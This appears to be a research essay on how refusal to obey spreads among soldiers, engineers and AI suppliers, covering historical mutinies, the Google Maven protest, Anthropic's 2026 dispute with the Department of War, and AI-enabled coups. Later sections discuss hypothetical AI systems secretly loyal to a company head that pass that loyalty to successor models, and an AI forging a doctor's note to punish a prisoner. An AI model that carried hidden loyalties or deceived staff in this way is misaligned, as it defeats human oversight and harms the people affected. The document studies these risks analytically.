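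Ducoulombier (2010), in *Une nouvelle histoire des mutineries de 1917*, reviews a study by the historian André Loez, who counted 111 mutinies in 61 divisions. Units typically mutinied when they expected to attack or return to the trenches, or when they heard a rumour of another mutiny. Strikes in Paris and a planned socialist peace conference in Stockholm had also made soldiers think that the war might end soon and that speaking up could help.

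The movement began to fade in early June. Loez thinks the mutineers could no longer see how they might win after the prime minister ruled out a compromise peace and the government refused passports for Stockholm. Commanders were also slowly regaining control. Smith stresses instead that the soldiers chose to return to duty, and that punishment came afterwards. These explanations are compatible, because a soldier who expects his comrades to go back has less reason to hold out.

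The mutiny shows how much each soldier's risk fell because so many took part. Smith estimates that 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers mutinied and cites an older count of 49 executions, so the army shot roughly one mutineer in every 500 to 600. It tried 3,427, or more than a tenth of them. The soldiers who refused in May did not know the risk would be this low.

Loez also compared 443 convicted mutineers with 1,314 soldiers tried for other disobedience that year. The two groups were about equally likely to have earlier convictions, but the mutineers were often younger and better educated, and only the mutineers included schoolteachers. Officers needed ringleaders to punish and may have picked the men who spoke well, so these differences do not prove that articulate young men started the mutinies.

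Repression helped spread a naval mutiny in Germany in 1918. In late October, sailors at Wilhelmshaven suspected that their admirals were planning a last battle against the British, although the government was already seeking an armistice. Some left their ships and others sabotaged them. The navy abandoned the operation and arrested several hundred men, according to 1914-1918-online's *Kiel Mutiny* (2016). Some of the ships with the most rebellious crews then sailed to Kiel, taking the mutiny to a city with a history of strikes.

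The sailors no longer had to fear a battle, but they now wanted to free their comrades. On 3 November soldiers fired on a march to the military prison and killed at least nine people. Thousands more sailors joined the next day, workers went on strike, and troops who came to restore order changed sides. Admiral Wilhelm Souchon, the naval commander in Kiel, released the prisoners because he doubted that he had enough men willing to shoot. Revolutionaries controlled Hamburg by 6 November, and the Kaiser abdicated on the 9th.

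American refusals in Vietnam were much more scattered. In August 1969, an infantry company that had lost many men in the Song Chang valley refused to advance. The Associated Press reported that a sergeant who came to persuade them said another company was still moving with only 15 men left. By his own account this was a lie, but the company moved. Like the coup-makers in Singh's theory, he had changed the men's beliefs about what other soldiers were doing.

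No general mutiny followed in Vietnam, even though many American soldiers disliked the war and the practice of "search and evade" was widespread. One reason may be that most of them went home after a year, whereas French soldiers in 1917 had no fixed date for leaving. A man with three months left could avoid danger and wait, which was safer than mutiny, and the constant turnover broke up groups who had learned to trust each other.

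### Officers who refused

On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian received an order to send 15,000 soldiers of China's 38th Group Army, with armoured vehicles, to Beijing to impose martial law on pro-democracy protesters. He said soldiers could not tell "good people and bad people" apart in such a crowd, and he would not lead the troops. He still telephoned the order to his political commissar. At his secret trial in 1990, he argued that he had not obstructed his unit, according to a transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

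The deployment went ahead without Xu. On 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. The Economist's *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* reports that Xu got five years in prison.

Xu had the rank and courage to refuse first, but he did so in a conference room and asked nobody to join him. Foreign newspapers and leaflets in the square reported his refusal, and prosecutors used these reports against him. It is unknown whether many soldiers heard or believed the news. To follow his example, they would also have needed to know that other units had heard it.

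Several South Korean officers obstructed martial law in December 2024 without any evident common plan. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it at 22:27 on 3 December, and the crisis lasted about six hours. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes three cases. Helicopters carrying troops to the National Assembly needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. The helicopters landed about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops to wait on the other side of a bridge. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, all seven members of the legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers.

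Enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote martial law down at 01:02. Nobody can prove that the vote would have failed without the delays, since lawmakers and citizens also pushed past soldiers and police. But Kim's refusals probably mattered, and he didn't need anyone to copy him, because he controlled a step that the operation couldn't skip. The threshold model doesn't capture this because it counts every refusal equally, even though one air controller who refuses may delay an operation more than ten riflemen who do.

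Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command, is a harder case because accounts of what he did conflict. Within days, Kwak told a lawmaker that Yoon had ordered him to remove lawmakers and that he had not passed the order on, according to South Korean media reports cited in NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). But in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, a subordinate recalls Kwak telephoning shortly before the vote and relaying an instruction to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out. Yoon denies ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. In September 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years for his part in the insurrection, and four other commanders to between 10 and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms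 for martial law roles* (2026). AFP's *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights* (2026) reports that Yoon's life sentence was still under appeal in December 2026.

In the same conversation with the lawmaker, Kwak said that whoever dragged lawmakers out would have to answer for it legally. The legal risk was serious only if martial law failed, so obeying became more dangerous as officers came to expect failure. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that South Korea had already imprisoned earlier leaders who took power by force, and that the soldiers had grown up with films and novels about this history.

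A single person can also save lives without stopping the wider operation. At My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing villagers. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) describes how he landed several times to help the villagers and argued with Lieutenant Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to rescue people from a bunker and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the civilians. He acted without waiting for Calley's men to refuse, though he depended on his crew. He also had his own aircraft and a view of the whole village, and he was not under Calley's command.

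### What makes security forces defect?

Armies responded very differently to the Arab uprisings of 2011, although the protests began within weeks of each other. Tunisia's army did not save President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who fled in January. Many news reports credited its chief, General Rachid Ammar, with refusing an order to fire on protesters, but it is doubtful that he received one. Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February. The generals then took power, so they may have been protecting their own position as much as the protesters.

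In Syria, thousands of soldiers deserted, but hardly any large units changed sides intact, and the elite forces stayed loyal to President Bashar al-Assad. Bahrain's security forces also stayed loyal to the monarchy, and troops from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states came to support it.

The best-known figures on defection come from Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. They estimated that non-violent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This figure makes sense only for odds, because 46 times even a 3% chance is more than 100%. If a fifth of campaigns without defections succeed, their odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying by 46 gives 11.5 to 1, or a 92% chance.

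Researchers have looked for several conditions that make defection more likely:

- **Conscription.** Conscripts come from the same families and towns as protesters, and expect to return there. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, found that non-violent campaigns were more likely to begin in countries with conscript armies. But Syria had conscripts too, as did the Egyptian riot police who attacked protesters, while NPR quotes a retired South Korean general who stresses that the troops at the National Assembly were all professionals.
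- **Ethnic ties.** McLauchlin (2010), in *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion*, argued that favouring one ethnic group binds its members to the government and gives other soldiers a reason to leave. This fits Syria, where many elite officers were Alawites like Assad, and Bahrain, whose Sunni rulers recruited few soldiers from the Shia majority and many Sunnis from abroad.
- **Parallel forces.** Many rulers keep a presidential guard or militia outside the regular army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'État*, found that coups were less likely to succeed against such rulers, though creating a new force could provoke an attempt. Soldiers who might refuse also have to consider whether the guard will shoot them.
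- **Contact with protesters.** In Cairo, people climbed onto tanks, embraced the crews and chanted that the army and the people were one hand. Ketchley (2014) argues in *The Army and the People Are One Hand!* that this made it harder for soldiers to attack. In Beijing in May 1989, crowds surrounded the first troops and pleaded with them, and the army pulled them back. It returned in June and opened fire.

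Whether defection causes success is much less certain than the figure of 46 suggests. In Singh's theory, soldiers abandon a government when they expect it to fall, so the prospect of success may itself cause defection. Something else, such as an economic collapse, may also cause a weak government to lose both its soldiers and its hold on power.

Suppose researchers study 100 campaigns against weak governments and 100 against strong ones. Against weak governments, 80% of campaigns see defections and 80% succeed. Against strong ones, both figures are 10%. Defection has no effect on success within either group. When the researchers combine the groups, 65 of the 90 campaigns with defections succeeded, compared with 25 of the 110 without. The odds of success appear almost nine times higher with defections because defections and success are both more common against weak governments.

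People may also choose peaceful protest where they already expect soldiers to hold back, as Cebul and Grewal's finding suggests. That would make peaceful protest look better at winning soldiers over than it is. Historians are also more likely to notice a refusal that preceded a revolution than one in a forgotten campaign. Defection probably helps campaigns, since a government that can't clear protesters from a square has lost an important means of staying in power, but its effect is likely to be much smaller than the raw comparison suggests.

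### Would refusal of an AI-directed order spread?

None of these soldiers refused a machine, so their cases are a better guide to how refusal spreads between people than to how many would want to refuse software. Soldiers might have lower thresholds because they feel no loyalty to a program, or higher ones because they assume it has information they lack. The French mutineers and the Kiel sailors also had human opponents who could give way. Souchon backed down because he feared his men would not shoot, but software would withdraw an order only if someone had designed it to or an officer overruled it.

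A shared grievance could form very quickly if one system directed many units. A colonel's bad judgement affects his own regiment, but a faulty update might send fifty companies down dangerous roads on the same morning. Soldiers would probably object most strongly to orders that endangered them, as in 1917, or required them to attack their own people. They would have much less reason to be angry about an order to strike a distant house that nobody in the crew can see.

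AI-directed orders might make the first refusal harder for other soldiers to see. If a gun crew refuses a fire mission, the software could send it to another crew without showing that the first had refused. Each crew that refused would then think it was the only one. Officers can also hide refusals, but usually not from everyone in the same camp. If a commander reads an AI-recommended order to a whole unit, refusal would be as visible as it has always been.

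Soldiers also need to talk to each other without their commanders listening. The French could do this in rest areas behind the lines, and the Kiel sailors could do it in port. Phones can now connect units hundreds of miles apart, but commanders can monitor or confiscate them, and a soldier who receives private messages can't tell what everyone else has heard. A group chat in which everyone can see the replies comes closer to Singh's broadcast, but prosecutors can use it to identify the participants.

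Many refusals depended on an officer who tolerated disobedience or stalled. In Vietnam, officers accepted false patrol reports, and in Seoul a colonel kept his men on the wrong side of a bridge. An officer who passes on an AI-recommended order can still do either, unless automatic records expose him. If an AI-issued order goes straight to the crew, there may be no officer in between to delay it.

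## Refusal by the engineers and companies that supply military AI

The people who build military software can refuse months or years before any particular order exists, while a colonel who stalls an order has only minutes or hours. An engineer can ask for other work, sign a petition or resign. A company can decline to bid for a contract, forbid certain uses in the terms of sale, stop supplying a customer, or train a model to refuse some requests.

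Engineers and companies that refuse to build or supply a military AI system can deny it to an armed force entirely, but their refusal withholds it from lawful strikes as well as unlawful ones.

### The Maven protest at Google

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage using computer vision, and Google joined that year. Most Google employees did not learn of the work until early 2018. Those who objected wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

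More than 3,000 people had signed by early April, and the total later passed 4,000, or about one in twenty employees. Google replied that its software only flagged images for humans to review. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but Pichai said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The staff had won an end to the contract, though not its immediate cancellation, and a much narrower policy than they had asked for. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, so they were asking Google to give up very little money. That October Google dropped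 out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

Palantir and other companies continued the work, which grew into the Maven Smart System. In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers its personnel AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

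Pi and colleagues list "strategic concession" among the ways institutions respond to demands about AI, and advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a first victory. Google's promises lasted almost seven years and seem to have lost it at least one chance at a large contract, so they had a practical effect. But the employees could not stop the company from withdrawing them.

### Later campaigns by staff

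| Campaign | Main demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2018 | Stop selling facial recognition to police | Amazon refused, then suspended police use in 2020 during the protests over George Floyd's murder |
| Microsoft, 2019 | Cancel a contract for army headsets worth about $480 million | Microsoft refused, and won a much larger contract in 2021 |
| Google and Amazon, from 2021 | Cancel Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel's government | Both companies kept the contract, and Google fired at least 28 people after sit-ins in 2024 |
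| Microsoft, 2024–2025 | End all work for Israel's military | Microsoft fired several protesters, then cut off some services to one military unit |

None of these campaigns immediately got what it asked for. When a company later gave in, something else had also changed. Microsoft acted in September 2025, after The Guardian and its partners revealed that intercepted Palestinian phone calls were stored on its servers. The staff campaign had made action more likely, but outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft would have acted without the published evidence.

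*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) notes signs that AI companies now meet less resistance from their staff over military work. That fits the record at Google, where management once conceded to a petition but later dismissed protesters. Some staff may have changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while others may have kept quiet after seeing the dismissals. Counting petitions can't distinguish between these explanations.

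The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 also brought organised pressure from inside the industry, but it concerned how fast companies develop the most capable models. It is harder for one employer to slow development than to end a contract. Google could leave Maven without other companies doing the same, and it knew what it would lose, whereas a company that slows down by itself may fall behind. Employees who want a slower pace therefore have to influence several companies at once, or governments.

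### Anthropic's two restrictions

In the largest dispute so far, the company itself refused. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force.

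In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In the department's AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

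Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each restriction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle and had offered to help make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds of democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

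Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If Parnell was right, the restriction on surveillance would not have constrained the department, and the dispute was only about who had the final say. But Amodei was worried about surveillance that is still legal, which a contract for all lawful uses would permit.

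The restrictions were narrower than much of the coverage implied. They did not stop the armed forces from using Claude to analyse intelligence or plan operations, so a commander could still issue orders based on its recommendations. It is less clear whether they prohibited an AI from issuing orders to a gun crew. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that automate both selecting and engaging a target, which would exclude a gun fired by a crew. But the contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", could be broad enough to cover such an order.

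Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions and couldn't see directly how the department used Claude. It relied on the department to keep its word, and would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts because it might sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

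Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. An unnamed official had already told Axios that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price", as Scientific American reported.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI around the same time.

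The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. He offered to supply the models at nominal cost during the transition, so that troops would not lose them in the middle of the war with Iran. Anthropic was refusing two future uses but was willing to keep supporting the operations under way.

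### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

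Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

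The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government under the other law on 25 September. The law that Lin applied concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk under this law without intending harm, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

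The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The first point is weak if it refers to the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second is more serious because it suggests the restrictions might affect a real operation, though Amodei maintains that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation.

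The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating for criticism, while the appeals court thought it was responding to the failed negotiations. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, since he threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected a contract term. But the failed negotiations don't explain why he told contractors to cut even unrelated ties with Anthropic, or why the memo complained about the press, so he may well have had both motives.

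The appeals court's explanation is the more worrying of the two for other suppliers. A company that fears retaliation for criticism can negotiate in private and say nothing to reporters, but that won't protect it if the government may blacklist it for refusing a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send employees into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk.

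On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says this one probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, Lin's order still blocks the broader measures, but the department can tell its contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it.

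### Should a supplier set limits?

A good argument for private limits is that developers know how their products fail. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei said that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behaved and did not second-guess the department's operational expertise. Manufacturers often warn customers that a product is unsafe for some purpose, and few people would call that a veto. The department can test Claude too, but an official ordered to field new models within 30 days of release may not have time to test them well.

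The case for limiting lawful surveillance is different because Anthropic knows no more than anyone else about how much privacy Americans should have. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress over surveillance policy, but not Amodei. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument in 2019 when he told protesting staff that the company would not withhold technology from elected institutions in democracies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

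Anthropic agrees that companies should not make military decisions, and its lawyer told the appeals court that a government that dislikes the terms can buy something else, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This argument is persuasive before a sale, but less so once the armed forces have built a model into their classified systems and gone to war, because replacing it may take months. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

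The department could reduce that uncertainty without punishing anyone. Hegseth's January strategy also called for systems whose parts can be replaced quickly, so the military doesn't depend on one supplier. If that works, a company's refusal would do much less harm to an operation and give the company much less influence.

Limits set by companies are fragile because a rival can supply what one company refuses to. Suppose four companies sell adequate models, and each has an even chance of refusing a certain use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is one in sixteen. In practice, they watch each other. A soldier who refuses is safer when more of his comrades also refuse, but a company gains more by agreeing as more competitors refuse, since the remaining suppliers can charge more. Refusal should therefore spread less easily among companies than among soldiers.

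A supplier's refusal can still matter if its product is better than its rivals' products. The government kept talking to Anthropic about its newer model, Mythos, while defending the blacklist in court. A refusal may also lead other people to examine the disputed use more closely. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

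Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, argues that law should set the limits, not the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone. Such a law would answer the democratic objection and bind every supplier equally. Until Congress passes one, the choice is between a company's own limits and whatever existing law allows. Private limits seem easiest to defend when they concern reliability, the buyer knows about them before signing, and the company helps the buyer move to another supplier.

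### Engineers and soldiers compared

An engineer who refuses military work may lose her job, but she doesn't risk prison like a soldier who disobeys a lawful order. She can also resign, which a soldier under contract usually can't do. But most American employees have no general right to turn down a task on grounds of conscience. Labour law protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, but it is much less certain to protect a protest about a customer. Foreign engineers on the most common skilled-work visa normally have only 60 days after their job ends to find another employer or leave the country. Engineers who disclose classified information to support their case can go to prison, as soldiers can.

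Engineers have more bargaining power than most soldiers because there are few of them and many companies want to hire them. Reis cites this scarcity as one reason for earlier successes. It helps senior researchers most and does little for employees who are easy to replace.

Engineers can also organise more easily than soldiers. At Google, anyone thinking of signing could see how many colleagues already had, while soldiers scattered across separate gun crews can't see who else would join them. But managers could read the same list, and the Google and Amazon workers who wrote against Project Nimbus in 2021 stayed anonymous. Anonymity protected them, but it also prevented colleagues from seeing whether anyone they trusted had signed.

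Companies are in some ways closer to soldiers. The Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude, much as conscription forces people to serve. But a company can afford years of litigation and can't go to prison. Anthropic's lawyers were in court within a week of the formal designation, whereas a soldier usually has to wait for a court martial to make his case.

Engineers and soldiers also know different things. An engineer may know that a model often mistakes tractors for rocket launchers, but she won't see the strike that results. The crew may see a tractor on the drone feed without knowing that the model often makes this mistake. If the supplier's test results never reach the crew, neither has enough information to object to that strike.

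## What happens when AI replaces the people who could refuse

Engineers and gunners can limit leaders by refusing to work only while leaders need many people to do their jobs. If machines could do those jobs, this check would weaken. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

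Their argument has four premises:

1. Rulers depend on many people, including soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do.
3. AI will be able to do their work, including the physical work of soldiers.
4. Whoever controls the AI can make it loyal to one person.

Davidson and colleagues discuss AI that outperforms the best human experts and can control robots. In April 2025, they considered this far beyond anything that existed, but noted that many researchers thought it plausible within five to ten years.

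### How many people does a ruler need?

A coup may need few people. Davidson and colleagues point out that some have succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Power is therefore less widely spread than the argument implies, and an army could become dangerous long before it had automated most of its units. Plotters would have little use for a fleet of robot minesweepers, but a few hundred armed machines in the capital might be enough.

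Rulers need many more people to govern than to seize power. In his AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. The country couldn't function well without people outside the army. AI that could run ministries, ports and power stations would weaken this check too, but running them would take far more machines than storming a parliament.

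### Do people refuse often enough to matter?

Human soldiers carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. When General Xu refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, the Chinese army found other officers to lead them. If soldiers usually obey such orders, replacing them with machines would remove little protection.

This objection is much weaker for mature democracies, where military coups are very rare. Davidson and colleagues think this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Wealth and popular elections probably also help, so the rarity of coups doesn't show how much soldiers' loyalty contributes. But if Davidson and colleagues are even partly right, automation would do the most damage in the countries where soldiers' willingness to refuse orders is the most effective check.

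### Could AI do the work?

Armed forces tend to adopt new technology cautiously, and an automated force would still need people to repair drones, load weapons and keep networks running. These technicians could refuse, and they might have more bargaining power than the soldiers they replaced because they would be fewer and their skills harder to find.

Most technicians' refusals take effect slowly. A drone that mechanics fuelled and armed on Monday can fly on Tuesday even if they all refuse to work that day. The 2024 martial law crisis in Seoul lasted about six hours. Technicians might bring down a new regime over several weeks but be unable to stop it from taking power, unless some of them could shut down the machines directly.

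Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to overcome the armed forces' caution, especially in a war, when a warning about coups may sound speculative next to a real enemy. They also expect millions of AI researchers to speed up weapons development, which is much less certain. Slower progress would give governments more time to prepare, but it may also make the problem easier to ignore, because each purchase would replace only a few people and no parliament would ever have to vote on giving up the check that human refusal provides.

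### Whose orders would the machines obey?

Making AI loyal to one person would be difficult, and many people would have reasons to prevent it. Generals would not want the president to command their forces without them, and legislators would fear losing their own power. A plotter would also hesitate to rely on machines that might not do what he intended.

But a leader wouldn't have to ask for personal loyalty. Heads of state often formally command their armed forces, so requiring military AI to obey the commander-in-chief could look like ordinary discipline. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the armed forces to program robots this way. American soldiers, by contrast, swear to support the Constitution and can judge for themselves when an order goes too far.

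AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The head of an AI company might train a model to serve him while appearing to serve the state, and then have it pass that loyalty on to models it helps build. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very hard to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, partly because it would take a lot of technical work. As AI takes over more of that work, fewer employees will be in a position to notice or object. People's ability to refuse therefore matters inside AI companies as well as armies.

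The most doubtful part of the argument is when AI could replace soldiers. But if machines can do soldiers' work and will obey one person, soldiers' ability to refuse orders seems unlikely to survive as a check on power unless somebody deliberately preserves it.

### The arithmetic of refusal

If a plan needs k people, all of them indispensable, and each independently refuses with probability p, the chance that they all comply is (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1, the chance that twenty people all comply is about 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If AI takes over the work of eighteen of them, the leader needs only two people to comply, and the chance that both do is 81% (0.9² = 0.81), even though each is as likely to refuse as before.

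The difference may matter most before anyone gives an order. A leader who expects to fail seven times out of eight will probably not try. Davidson and colleagues think many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had a clear chance of success. A count of failed coups would therefore miss many of the attempts that the risk of refusal prevents.

The formula assumes that people don't influence each other and that the leader can't replace them. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and dropping them changes the results a lot.

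| Assumption | Chance that the plan goes ahead with 20 people | With 2 people |
|---|---|---|
| People decide independently | 12% | 81% |
| People share a view of whether the order is wrong | 51% | 82% |
| Each person who complies halves the next one's chance of refusing | 81% | 86% |
| The leader has one substitute for each person | 82% | 98% |

Now suppose everyone sees the order the same way. There is an even chance that it looks acceptable to all of them, in which case nobody refuses. Otherwise it looks wrong to all of them, and each person refuses with probability 0.2. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 0.1, but all twenty people now comply about half the time.

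In the third case, the leader asks people one at a time, and each sees that the earlier ones complied. The first has a 10% chance of refusing, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. In the last case, the leader replaces anyone who refuses with a substitute who is equally likely to refuse, so each post has a 1% chance of staying empty.

The simple formula probably exaggerates how much protection twenty people provide, and so how much automation would remove. If each person's compliance strongly influences the next person's, cutting the number from twenty to two raises the leader's chance only from 81% to 86%.

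The threshold model shows that influence can also help people who refuse. This matters only when the leader can manage without some people, because otherwise a single refusal stops the plan. If the leader needed only fifteen of the twenty, and each person decided independently, the plan would go ahead about 99% of the time. Refusals would have to spread from person to person to stop it reliably.

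The case with substitutes is especially relevant to AI because a machine could be the substitute. China's army had about two weeks to work around Xu's refusal. In Seoul, Colonel Kim could delay the helicopters because nobody else could quickly take over control of the airspace, but software on standby might have done so in seconds. People in such posts could keep their jobs but lose their power to block an operation, and they would then have much less reason to risk prison by refusing.

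### How AI could weaken refusal without replacing anyone

People can refuse to take part in a crime only if they recognise it. Software could divide an operation into small requests that each look routine, and give every recipient a believable reason.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine a similar case in a prison where an AI gives staff their orders through a screen. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save her eyesight. To punish her for insulting a guard, the AI forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The pharmacist thinks he is following medical advice, so he has no reason to refuse.

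In the formula, splitting up a task lowers p, not k. If twenty people each see so little of the plan that their individual chance of refusing falls from 10% to 1%, all twenty will comply about 82% of the time, which is about as often as two people who understand what they are doing.

People also need time and information to object. Annett and Giordano argue that as a system proves fast and consistent, its users question it less and may come to give its reasoning as much weight as their own. The same data systems may both guide a strike and measure its effects, leaving commanders to infer what happened without observing it directly. A soldier who would refuse a tenth strike if he knew the ninth had killed a family might never find out. Annett and Giordano's argument is a prediction, not an experimental result, and the West Point cadets who rejected most of an AI's wrong advice suggest that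 such deference isn't inevitable.

Monitoring could expose people who are likely to refuse. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to expand surveillance and help governments enforce laws selectively against their opponents. An armed force could use similar tools to search messages and duty records for signs of doubt. If a commander removed half of the likely refusers before choosing his twenty people, the chance that all twenty complied would rise from 12% to about a third.

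But monitoring could backfire. The software would wrongly flag some loyal soldiers, and punishing them might turn them against their commanders.

Responsibility can also seem to lie with the machine. Annett and Giordano warn that authority becomes spread across designers, commanders and operators, so each may assume somebody else made the decision. One of Lavender's users found strikes easier because a machine had chosen the targets.

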